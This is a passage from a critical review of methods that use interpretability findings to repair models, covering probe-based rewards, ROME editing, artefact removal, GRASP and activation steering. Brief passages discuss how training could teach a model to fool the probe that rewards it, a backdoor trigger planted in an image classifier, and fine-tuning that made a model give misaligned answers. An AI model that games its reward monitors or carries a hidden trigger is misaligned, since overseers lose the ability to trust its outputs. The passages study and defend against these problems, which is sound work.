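The SHAP maps come from the training images, their labels and the first classifier, so they add no outside information. The developer adds a second network and another round of training. Combining two networks often raises accuracy whatever the second one has learned, which could explain a gain. An earlier method from the same group also fed SHAP explanations through an extra branch, and its accuracy ranged from 0.1 points below the original classifier to 0.4 points above it. This counts slightly against that explanation because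 it shows that an extra branch is not always enough, though the two methods differ in other ways. Without a control that trains the branch on maps from other images, the results don't show how much the content of the maps contributed.

IMPACTX uses the correct class only in training, where it is harmless. An earlier experiment shows the effect of using it at test time as well. In *Strategies to exploit XAI to improve classification systems*, Apicella, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2023) computed an attribution map for the correct class of every test image and blanked out everything that didn't count towards that class. Accuracy on STL-10 rose from 66.3% to 98.2%.

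To compute the map for "ship", the program must already have the correct label, and the shape of the mask can reveal that label. The limit from the informational argument doesn't apply here, because it assumes that an explanation depends only on the input and the model, and this one also depends on the label. Apicella and colleagues say it is unrealistic to assume that the label is available, but they did so to find out whether an ideal explanation could help. The experiment is mainly useful as a warning, because the same leak would be much harder to notice in a more complicated system.

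### When explanation data helps

In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) studied the conditions more systematically. The explanations in their experiments give reasons for a case's label, not for a trained model's behaviour, and people wrote the ones for real data. But a program that feeds explanations back to a model faces many of the same problems.

Hase and Bansal distinguish three ways to use an explanation in training. It can be a *target* that the model learns to produce, an *input* that the model receives, or a *prior* that favours some parameter settings over others. IMPACTX uses its maps as targets, AMPLIFY uses its rationales as inputs, and Ross and colleagues' explanation constraint is a prior. Hase and Bansal thought inputs were the most promising. Their system searches the explanations of past cases for ones that seem relevant to a new case and gives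 those to the classifier. The classifier never receives the explanation for the case it is classifying, because people's explanations tend to reveal the label.

They tested the system on an artificial task. Each case is a list of 20 whole numbers, and the label depends on whether one number occurs more often than another. The first two entries determine which two numbers to compare. For example, a list that starts with 962 and 1 might get the label 1 if it has more 80s than 40s, and the explanation is that 962 goes with 80 and 40. The task had 500 such rules, with ten training cases for each.

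Accuracy was about 62% without explanations and above 98% with them. Training on ten times as many cases without explanations gave only 87%. Here the explanations supplied facts that the model would otherwise have had to infer from a handful of examples.

On three real datasets, the same system made no significant difference. One dataset involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the other two involve identifying how two things in a sentence are related. With all the training data, accuracy changed by between −0.03 and +0.35 points. On one of the relation datasets, increasing the ordinary training data from 5,000 to 10,000 cases added 1.28 points.

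Hase and Bansal suggest that at least one of six conditions failed on the real data:

1. The model can work out something relevant from the input and the explanation together that it can't work out as well from the input alone.
2. Some easily computed feature links a new case to the right explanations.
3. The explanations of old cases apply to new ones.
4. The model knows how to interpret the explanations, or can learn to.
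5. The classifier is reasonably good before the search component starts to learn.
6. The search component is reasonably good before the classifier starts to learn.

The first condition is the hardest for automatic feedback to meet. If a program computes an explanation from a model and returns it to the same model, the explanation comes from what the model has learned. It can still help by putting that knowledge in a more convenient form, as the added words may have done in translation. But unlike the explanations in the artificial task, it can't supply a missing fact.

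The fourth condition matters for shortcuts. In one experiment, each list contained a second pair of numbers that always agreed with the right pair in training but not in the test. Although the model received the correct explanation every time, its test accuracy was only about 75%, the score for answering 1 whenever *either* pair favours it. Accuracy stayed at about that level even when the explanation named only the pair that mattered. A person would take the two named numbers as a hint to count them, but nothing in training led the model to treat the extra numbers as an instruction. It learned to use the full explanations only when the two pairs sometimes disagreed in training. An explanation that names the right feature may therefore fail to remove a shortcut unless the training data also include cases where the shortcut is wrong.

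### Internal readings as a reward

A more recent method uses probes to teach a language model to correct its own false claims. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, applied it to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, so they have an interest in showing that probe readings are useful.

The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. For long factual answers, the reward depends on whether each claim is true. A stronger model with web search can check the claims, but running it on every output is expensive. Prasad and colleagues therefore used the stronger model to label a limited number of examples, then trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations.

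First, Gemma wrote long answers to questions about biology, law, history and other subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the factual claims and checked them on the web. One probe learned to find the claims, and a second learned to detect which were false. The second probe had an AUC of 0.94 on held-out examples.

When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma gets a separate prompt to decide whether to keep, retract or correct it, and to write the retraction or correction. Gemini also labelled a sample of these responses, and two more probes were trained to recognise good retractions and good corrections. Their score was the main part of the reward. The program multiplied it by two ratings from the original Gemma, one for whether the response was readable and one for whether it was on topic.

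In use, the retrained model writes an answer while the first two probes check it for false claims. When they flag one, the model writes 32 possible responses, the reward probes help pick the best, and the system inserts it into the answer before the model continues.

### What produced the 58% reduction

The whole system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Suppose the original would have made 100. The reduction breaks down as follows:

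- **10** disappear because the retrained model makes fewer false claims in the first place, even with no probes running. This is a side effect, since the reward was for retractions and corrections.
- **35** disappear because the corrections are in the text as the model writes it. After reading its own corrections, the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer.
- **13** disappear because a retraction or correction resolves the false claim it was written for, after subtracting any new errors.

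The remaining 42 stay in the answer, partly because the probes flagged only 56% of the false claims and the model mishandled 42% of those it was asked about.

The largest part of the reduction therefore comes from changing the text the model reads, which doesn't require retraining. The original Gemma, monitored by the same probes and with its own corrections inserted, achieved a reduction of about 31%. The retrained model also achieved 31% when the system left its corrections out of the text. Part of the 35 points may come from making fewer claims. Answers with inserted corrections contained 59.1 factual claims on average, compared with 63.6 from the original model. The retrained model made 63.4 without inserted corrections, so the first 10 points don't come from making fewer claims.

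Prasad and colleagues found little change in the other abilities they tested. Most benchmark scores moved by less than a point, and the largest drop was from 69.2 to 67.2 on a broad test of knowledge. But Gemini graded the final answers using much the same prompts and tools that had produced the training labels. If it systematically fails to flag some kind of false claim, the probes could learn the same error, and the evaluation would miss it. The researchers also checked labels by hand, which reduces this risk.

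The new information came from Gemini and the web, and the probes made it much cheaper to use. Rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 in computing, roughly a ninetieth of the estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything. This saving doesn't show that the probes produce a better model than Gemini's direct verdicts would.

When the original model wrote 256 responses to each flagged claim, using the probes to choose among them resolved nearly 15 percentage points more of the claims than using Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. Prasad and colleagues take this as a sign that the activations contain a judgement that Gemma can't express when asked. That may be right, but the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, while Gemma gave its ratings without that training. A matched control would use the same labels to train Gemma to give ratings, or to train a small classifier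 on the text alone.

### How training can spoil an internal reading

The reward probes read the activations of the *original* model, which stays fixed throughout training. The model under training writes a response y, and the original model then reads it. If p is the probe, h₀ gives the original model's activations and h_θ gives those of the model under training, the reward depends on

$$p\bigl(h_0(y)\bigr) \quad\text{instead of}\quad p\bigl(h_\theta(y)\bigr)$$

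In the first version, training can raise the score only by changing the text, while in the second it can also change how the model represents the text. Suppose bad corrections produce a high value along some direction in the activations, and the probe gives a low reward when that value is high. Training could then lower the value without improving the corrections. The reward would go up, but the probe would no longer detect bad corrections.

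Reading from a fixed model removes this route, but the model could still learn to write false corrections that the probe happens to score highly. The ratings for readability and relevance rule out some of these, such as strings of nonsense, but not fluent ones. Any imperfect measure has this weakness when training optimises for it hard enough, because outputs that exploit its mistakes get the same reward as good ones.

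A probe reading also becomes less useful as a check once training has rewarded it, because a high score may then show only that the model has learned to score highly, rather than that it has made a good correction. Prasad and colleagues left the two probes meant to detect false claims out of the reward, so those probes remain more independent checks.

They found no sign of evasion. In one training run, the reward probes selected equally good responses whether they were applied to the original model's activations or the retrained model's. Gemini's verdicts also became more favourable as the reward rose, as expected if the model was learning the intended behaviour. These results support the precaution they took but don't show what would have happened without it. They say further training might change the result.

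### Does any of this contradict the original argument?

The argument that an explanation can't raise accuracy assumes a fixed model, and each of these methods changes some part of the system. AMPLIFY comes closest to leaving it fixed, because GPT-3's parameters never change. But AMPLIFY adds new examples with correct answers to the prompt, and a language model's output depends on its prompt as well as the question. In the terms used for repair, the developer has changed the deployed system. *Features as Rewards* changes the model's parameters, using verdicts from a stronger model that could look things up.

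*Learning by Interpreting* and IMPACTX use no labels beyond the original training data. They show that accuracy can rise without outside information if someone retrains the model or adds another network. This is consistent with the informational argument, which applies only to an ideal reader, but it counts against the looser claim that an explanation can help only if a person adds knowledge to it.

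How much the explanations themselves contributed is less certain. The clearest evidence comes from Mistral-7B, where attributions added three points over random key words, but words the model chose itself did equally well. The translation experiment also suggests that explanations help, but it leaves open whether a plain first draft would have worked. For the probes, the better-supported benefit is lower cost, since a developer who could afford to have Gemini check every response could train on those verdicts directly.

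## Editing a model where an explanation locates the fault

Retraining adjusts a whole network to fix what may be a single fault. If an explanation showed which part of the network was responsible, a developer could change that part and leave the rest alone. Localisation is the search for that part. Using it for repair assumes that a behaviour is best changed where the network stores it.

Many researchers have checked their localisation of a behaviour by editing the part of the model it identified and confirming that the behaviour changed. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that this check doesn't show whether editing a different part would have worked just as well.

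### Tracing one fact

Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", a GPT language model continues with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find which of the model's internal states carry that answer. It runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the program saves its activations for every word at every layer.
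2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the program puts back one saved state, for one word at one layer, and lets the model continue from there.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored state carried information about the answer. Hase and colleagues express the recovery as a fraction:

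$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

In their version of the example, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise. A state that brought the probability back to 0.462 would have a tracing effect of 0.5. In practice, they restored five neighbouring layers at a time.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the last piece of the subject's name, could recover 8.7 of them. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each word separately. On that last piece of the name, restoring an MLP's output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with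 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

### Rewriting the fact

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a weight matrix W in one of these MLPs as a lookup table. The matrix takes a key k, a list of numbers representing the subject, and returns a value v = Wk, another list representing the information retrieved about that subject.

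To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes its key k\* by averaging the activations over about 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the matrix so that the key returns the new value:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

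C, estimated from Wikipedia, summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, a factor that is close to zero for most keys that are unlike the Space Needle's. The change is "rank-one" because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row.

On a test of 10,000 factual statements, GPT-2 XL gave the required answer to 22.2% before editing and 99.8% after ROME edited the model for each one. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer did almost as well, at 99.6%. Someone has to supply the new information in each edit, which is the required answer. Causal tracing supplies only the location, so its value for repair depends on how much the choice of location affects the edit.

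### Does tracing show where to edit?

Hase and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They collected 652 facts that the model completed correctly, and used ROME to replace each with a falsehood at one layer after another. They measured success by the rewrite score, the share of the possible rise in the false answer's probability that the edit achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}$$

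If an edit raised "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.99, for example, the score would be 0.99.

Editing layer 6, ROME's usual choice in GPT-J, worked slightly worse for facts with a large tracing effect at that layer (the correlation was −0.13), though it should have worked best for them if the place of storage mattered. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, tracing effects alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

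The last comparison is less decisive than it looks, because nearly every edit succeeded. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure at the last layer, and tracing had little variation left to explain. But when they scored the edits on reworded prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, leaving most of it unexplained, and tracing still added just 2.4 points.

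They also considered whether facts might be spread across so many layers that every edit reaches part of the fact. For 74 of the 652 facts, tracing pointed to only a few layers, yet tracing added just 0.2 points for these too. The results were similar on GPT-2 XL, on a second set of facts, and with a different localisation method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

### Four other editing tasks

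Inserting a falsehood differs from tracing in several ways, so Hase and colleagues tried four tasks that resemble tracing more closely. In their example, the model correctly places the Autonomous University of Madrid in Spain. The table shows the variance in the rewrite score that tracing explained beyond the choice of layer, in percentage points, for ROME and for fine-tuning five neighbouring layers.

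| Task | Aim of the edit | ROME | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (original task) | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject | 0.3 | 3.2 |

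Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which has the same noisy input and the same target as tracing. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing result. Hase and colleagues say that fact forcing has little practical use. Fact amplification is the closest of the five to a repair, since it makes a correct answer more likely. For that problem, tracing added at most 1.1 points with any of the four editing methods they tried.

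### Why the right location can be the wrong place to edit

Suppose three layers each add to a running total of scores for the possible answers. Layer 2 adds 3 points to "Seattle", and the other two add nothing. Tracing would correctly identify layer 2 as the source of "Seattle", but adding 5 points to "Paris" at any of the three layers would make "Paris" win 5 to 3. The best layer to edit is the one where the change disturbs other answers least, which tracing doesn't measure.

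Real networks also build up information layer by layer, and Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured, similarly, that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. This explanation is incomplete, because later layers depend on suitable input from earlier ones, and Hase and colleagues cite evidence that rearranging layers arbitrarily does great damage.

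The best layer to edit also depends on what the developer wants to preserve. An edit to an island's stated location can make the model start describing the island as a university campus. When Hase and colleagues measured this kind of damage, later layers were generally better places to edit, the opposite of what they found on most of their other measures.

Tracing was still useful at a coarser level. It pointed to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But it did not show which layer to edit for an individual fact.

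Both models in the study are now old and small, and Hase and colleagues warn that larger models may behave differently. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME layer by layer to Mamba-2.8b, which has a different architecture from GPT, and to Pythia-2.8b. Success rates by layer show where editing works on average, but testing Hase and colleagues' claim on a newer model would also require comparing tracing and editing results for each fact.

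### Removing artefacts from image classifiers

Localisation has guided repairs more directly in image classifiers, where the aim is usually to stop the network from using a shortcut. In *Finding and removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022) first group attribution maps that look alike. If one group highlights a watermark, a person can recognise it as an artefact. They then find a direction in the network's activations that separates images with the artefact from those without it.

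They propose two ways to use the direction. A-ClArC adds the artefact to other training examples and fine-tunes the network, so that the artefact stops predicting the class. P-ClArC needs no training and removes the direction from the activations. In its simplest form, if *a* is the list of activations and *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, the network continues with

$$a' = a - (v^{\top}a)\,v$$

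On coloured digits, Anders and colleagues also removed a random direction as a control. This harmed the network, so the choice of direction mattered. On ImageNet photographs, the results were mixed compared with a network that had only been given more training. They don't claim that P-ClArC improves generalisation.

Removing a direction can do damage because the direction may also carry legitimate information. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) used attributions to isolate a group of directions that responded to Chinese characters in photographs. The group identified images where the network relied on the characters (AUC 0.909). Subtracting its contribution from the prediction removed the shortcut's influence, but such groups also contained some legitimate evidence, especially evidence against the class. *Reactive Model Correction*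 (2024) reduces the damage by applying P-ClArC only when conditions based on the model and its explanations are met, rather than to every image.

### Choosing the layer by the effect of an edit

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, combined attribution with rank-one editing. Their method needs at least one pair of images, one with the misleading feature and a copy without it. The edit makes a layer respond to the first image as it already responds to the copy. For skin photographs with coloured patches, they made the copies by hand, covering each patch with skin from elsewhere in the picture. The person who made the copy therefore supplies the knowledge that the patch is irrelevant.

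To choose the layer, they attribute the difference between the two predictions to the features in each layer. In every layer, the attributions sum to the whole difference, so their total can't show which layer to edit. They therefore weight each layer's attributions by the direction in which a rank-one edit would change that layer, and pick the layer with the largest result. After editing it, they repeat the calculation and may choose a different layer next.

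In one experiment, a faint logo was added to about half the training images of one class. The table shows accuracy on that class without and with the logo. The numbers in brackets show how many cleaned images each method used.

| Method | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: logo | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 94.4% | 100.0% | 81.3% | 91.7% |
| Fine-tuning (20) | 89.0% | 99.6% | 64.6% | 75.0% |
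| P-ClArC (20) | 16.9% | 17.1% | 8.3% | 10.9% |
| A-ClArC (20) | 76.8% | 79.3% | 75.7% | 82.3% |
| Edit at last layer (1) | 96.7% | 98.9% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| Edit at chosen layers (1) | 94.3% | 96.2% | 81.7% | 85.8% |
| Edit at chosen layers (20) | 94.3% | 94.4% | 81.3% | 83.3% |

With 20 cleaned images, the accuracy gap between images with and without the logo shrank from 5.6 points to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and from 10.4 to 2.1 on ImageNet. The gap shrank because accuracy on images with the logo fell, while accuracy on clean images barely changed. The same happened on the skin photographs, where the gap shrank from 26 points to 1.5 and clean accuracy went from 61.5% to 61.0%. The networks relied less on the shortcut, but these tests don't show that they became more accurate. Testing pictures of other classes with the logo added would have shown whether the edit prevents mistakes.

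In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a hidden trigger that made it assign 99.9% of marked images to the attacker's chosen class. Fine-tuning on one cleaned image lowered the attack's success rate to 73.1%. A rank-one edit at the last layer, also using one cleaned image, lowered it to 2.6%, and editing the layers chosen by attribution lowered it to 1.3%. Overall accuracy was 93.7% before and after this last repair. Most of the improvement therefore came from the editing technique, and choosing the layers by attribution added a little.

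Choosing the layer helped more on Waterbirds, the bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. Editing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 66.8%, and editing the chosen layers raised it to 69.2%. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.7%, so this is a repair, but not an impressive one. Group DRO reached only 63.6% in this comparison, whereas Jo and colleagues reported 90.6% for the same method on the same dataset. The networks and training differed, but a developer who could train as Jo and colleagues did would not need the edited network.

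Yang and colleagues edited each layer separately in 12 networks to see which edit worked best, and attribution had picked the best layer in 9 of them. They didn't compare its choices with random ones, but random choice would have picked the best layer in about one network. This is strong evidence that attribution finds good places to edit. It is less useful in networks like these, which had only 8 to 16 candidate layers, because a developer could try them all and keep the best. It would save more work in a network with hundreds of candidates.

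This result doesn't conflict with the findings of Hase and colleagues. Causal tracing measures where information about an answer is present. The score Yang and colleagues used estimates how much a particular edit would change the prediction, which is much closer to what a developer needs to know.

### Blocking a shortcut during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also introduce a fault into a language model. In one case, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. This didn't happen when the same kind of code was presented as educational. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) infer that the first model had learned a malicious persona along with the coding task. Their method, GRASP, is meant to locate the unwanted part of what a model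 learns without anyone labelling it.

GRASP fine-tunes the model twice. After the first round, it finds the strongest single pattern in the change to each weight matrix, described by an output direction *u* and an input direction *v*. It then discards that round and fine-tunes the original model again, subtracting the part of each update *g* that follows the pattern:

$$g' = g - \langle g,\, uv^{\top}\rangle\, uv^{\top}$$

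where the angle brackets measure how much of the pattern *g* contains. Whatever the original model already represented along those directions remains.

After ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, 4.0% of a 32-billion-parameter coding model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. GRASP reduced this to zero, and the model scored 92.3% on the coding task, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The same intervention with a direction found from labelled answers left 3.3% of answers misaligned after two passes through the data, while GRASP left none. The choice of direction therefore seems to matter, although the main comparisons don't include a random direction.

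Two experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model applied the directions from GRASP in different ways. In one, the training data contained subtly bad medical advice, and the researchers wanted the model to keep that style only for medical questions. In the other, the training data were financial advice from Reddit, mostly from right-leaning posts.

| Use of the direction | Medical: misaligned general answers | Medical: keeps trained style (0–5) | Finance: right-leaning political answers | Finance: quality of advice (0–5) |
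|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 2.7% | 2.28 | 47.3% | 0.77 |
| Removed from activations during training | 1.3% | 2.85 | 45.9% | 0.87 |
| Removed from activations in use | 0.3% | 1.18 | 41.6% | 0.82 |
| Blocked in weight updates (GRASP) | 0.5% | 2.28 | 39.7% | 0.99 |

The results depended heavily on how the researchers used the same starting directions. On the medical data, removing the directions from the activations while the model was running gave the fewest misaligned answers, but it also made the model refuse 65 of 800 questions and largely lose the style it had learned.

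The finance result is a gain only over ordinary fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, the model gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time and scored 1.69 for advice quality, better than every fine-tuned version on both measures.

GRASP's method of identifying faults also relies on the assumption that the unwanted pattern is consistent across the training examples and more surprising to the original model than the task itself. But a developer might want to teach a model such a pattern, for instance a distinctive style of legal writing, and GRASP could then stop the model from learning it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the directions and using domain knowledge to judge whether they are worth removing.

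## Correcting language model errors by steering

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged, whereas a weight edit changes the model permanently. Like a weight edit, steering usually starts from an explanation, because a developer first has to find something inside the model that corresponds to the behaviour she wants to change.

### Finding a direction and adding it

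The most common method starts with two sets of prompts, one where the model behaves as the developer wants and one where it doesn't. She records the activations h at one layer for every prompt, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other to get a steering vector:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{wanted}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{unwanted}]$$

When the model reads a new prompt, the program adds a multiple of this vector at the same layer, and the later layers continue from the altered activations:

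$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the steering strength. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) when the model detects a danger in a medical message and (1, 1) when it misses one. The steering vector is the difference, (2, 0). For a new message with activations (1, 2), steering at strength 1 gives (3, 2). This may change the answer if the later layers use the first activation to determine whether to warn the patient. If they use only the second, steering has no effect, even though the first activation distinguishes detected dangers from missed ones.

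With a sparse autoencoder, the developer looks for a feature that responds to the property and clamps it, which means holding it at a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe a version that leaves everything else in the activations as it was. If the feature's current value is z and its direction is d, clamping it to α gives

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z)\,d$$

so clamping also adds a vector, but only as much of it as each input needs.

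Steering combines an explanation with a possible repair. Finding a steering vector doesn't change the model, but adding it to a layer's activations changes the deployed system. This is true even though the weights stay fixed, because adding the same vector every time has the same effect as storing it in the layer as an extra constant.

Steering can also test an explanation. Barez and colleagues treat a reliable change in behaviour after adding a vector as evidence that the vector's direction influences that behaviour. They warn that this doesn't show how the model normally produces the behaviour, because the vector may affect several features at once. A direction found on one kind of data may also fail on another.

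### Missed hazards in medical messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could correct dangerous mistakes. They gave two language models 400 messages and asked whether each contained a clinical hazard, such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. Physicians had judged 144 of the messages hazardous and the rest benign. Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck model from Guide Labs, detected 51 of the hazards, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, detected 65.

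They tried four methods:

- *Concept steering* (Steerling-8B). For each message, they chose 20 concepts associated with that type of hazard and set them to fixed values between 0 and 1.
- *Autoencoder steering* (Qwen). They trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 and clamped the 20 features most associated with hazards.
- *Activation patching* (Qwen). At layer 22, they added the average difference between the activations for detected and missed hazards. They chose the layer with the "logit lens", which shows what words a layer's activations already favour.
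- *Vector steering* (Qwen). They added the same kind of difference at layer 23, where a probe had best separated hazardous messages from benign ones.

Activation patching and vector steering are therefore almost the same method, applied one layer apart. The table shows how many missed hazards each method fixed and how many correct detections it broke. The concept results cover only hazards in messages that a physician wrote for the study.

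| Intervention | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Random features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
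| Vector steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Vector steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The probe at layer 23 separated hazardous from benign messages with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has nearly perfect knowledge of the hazards and that interpretability methods "cannot correct language model errors" by using that knowledge. Both claims go further than the evidence supports.

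### Why two of the methods failed

The concept result in the table comes from the best of five settings, which switched the hazard concepts off. If those concepts helped the model recognise hazards, switching them off should have made it miss more hazards. Switching off random concepts had much the same effect, so the 17 fixes probably had little to do with hazards.

They may not have had much to do with concepts either. Steerling-8B picked its words partly at random, so any small disturbance could change its answer. It had detected 36% of the physician-written hazards. If every hazard had a 36% chance of detection on each run, rerunning the model without steering would fix about 30 of the 85 misses and break about 30 of the 47 detections. Some hazards are easier to detect than others, so the real numbers would be lower. An unsteered rerun is the control needed to measure how much lower.

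Steerling-8B was also barely able to do the task, flagging 35% of the hazardous messages and 30% of the benign ones. Its concepts hardly responded to the messages, with 99.92% of their values below 0.01. Steering didn't repair this model, but the experiment is weak evidence about concept steering in a model whose concepts are active.

Autoencoder steering changed no answers, even when Basu and colleagues doubled the values or clamped random features. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but adding a vector at a single, later layer of the same model did change some answers. The clamping may have been too weak, or a programming error may have kept it from taking effect. Raising the strength until the text changed would have ruled out both possibilities.

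The autoencoder was unlikely to be good. Basu and colleagues had no ready-made one for Qwen, so they trained their own on 62,662 activations from the same 400 messages, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. About 1,455 features were active at a time, compared with about 10 in the autoencoders that Jørgensen and Hansen used. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder trained on more text might isolate hazards better.

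### How good the best vector was

At strength 10, vector steering raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80, or from 45% to 56%. The improvement probably comes at least partly from the specific direction rather than from disturbing the model in general, because a random direction at strength 5 caused a net loss, while the steering vector at that strength had a net gain of 10. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10.

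The researchers describe no held-out cases for the steering vector. They computed it from all 65 detected and 79 missed hazards, tried five strengths, and counted fixes among those same hazards. They did test the probes on messages left out of training, and they left out each message when choosing its concepts. Holding out messages for the vector too would have shown whether it works on a new patient's message.

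They also don't report the effect of strong steering on the 256 benign messages. A vector that made Qwen recommend a doctor for everyone would fix every missed hazard but be useless for triage. Without a count of false alarms, readers can't tell whether the 15 extra detections are a repair.

The scoring makes the result even harder to interpret. A program counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". But according to the prompt, a care coordinator had passed on the message, so a sensible answer might be "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the program didn't count. With a better list of phrases, Qwen's unsteered detections rose from 65 to 105. So Qwen may have recognized about half of the 79 hazards it was scored as missing, but used phrases that weren't on the original list.

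Basu and colleagues reply that the scoring doesn't bias the comparison because it was the same with and without steering. That would hold if the vector were built independently of the scoring, but it is the difference between answers the program counted and answers it didn't, so it may partly push Qwen towards the expected phrases. Rescoring the steered answers with the better list would test this.

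### The gap between the probe and the model

Basu and colleagues describe a 53-percentage-point gap between the information in Qwen's internal states and its output, which they calculate by subtracting Qwen's 45.1% detection rate from the probe's AUC of 98.2%. These numbers measure different things, because a detection rate depends on how readily a system raises the alarm and an AUC doesn't. A model can rank every hazard above every benign message and still detect few hazards if its cut-off is too strict.

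The paper's other results allow a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96.25% of messages correctly, so it made 15 mistakes. It therefore detected at least 129 of the 144 hazards (90%) and raised at most 15 false alarms, compared with Qwen's 40. The gap in detections was large under the original scoring, but it shrinks to between 24 and 39 hazards with the better list of phrases, which gives Qwen 105 detections.

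Another problem is that a message's source predicts whether it is hazardous. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while 188 of the 256 benign messages came from real patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. A rule that called every physician-written message hazardous would be right 80% of the time and have an AUC of about 0.83, without using any medical knowledge. The hospital was the same kind of shortcut in the pneumonia data of Zech and colleagues.

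The probe must have used more than the source of each message. It made at most 15 mistakes on the 200 physician-written messages, so it was right on at least 92.5% of them, whereas calling every one hazardous would have been right on 66%. The real messages contained only 12 hazards, and the probe could have missed them all and still had its published accuracy. Basu and colleagues list the small number of hazards in the real messages as a limitation, but they don't discuss the source as a shortcut or give the probe's results for each source.

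The probe's success also doesn't show that Qwen had identified which messages were dangerous. The AUC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing, so words such as "overdose" might be enough to get that score. Training a word-count classifier on the same 400 labels would show how much of the probe's 0.982 depends on the model.

### Using the probe as an alarm

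Basu and colleagues also suggest leaving the model's answers unchanged and using the probe as a separate safety monitor that sends suspicious messages to a person. This would be a repair if the clinic acted on the alarms and caught more hazards, without getting more false alarms than it could handle. On these 400 messages, the probe would outperform every form of steering they tried.

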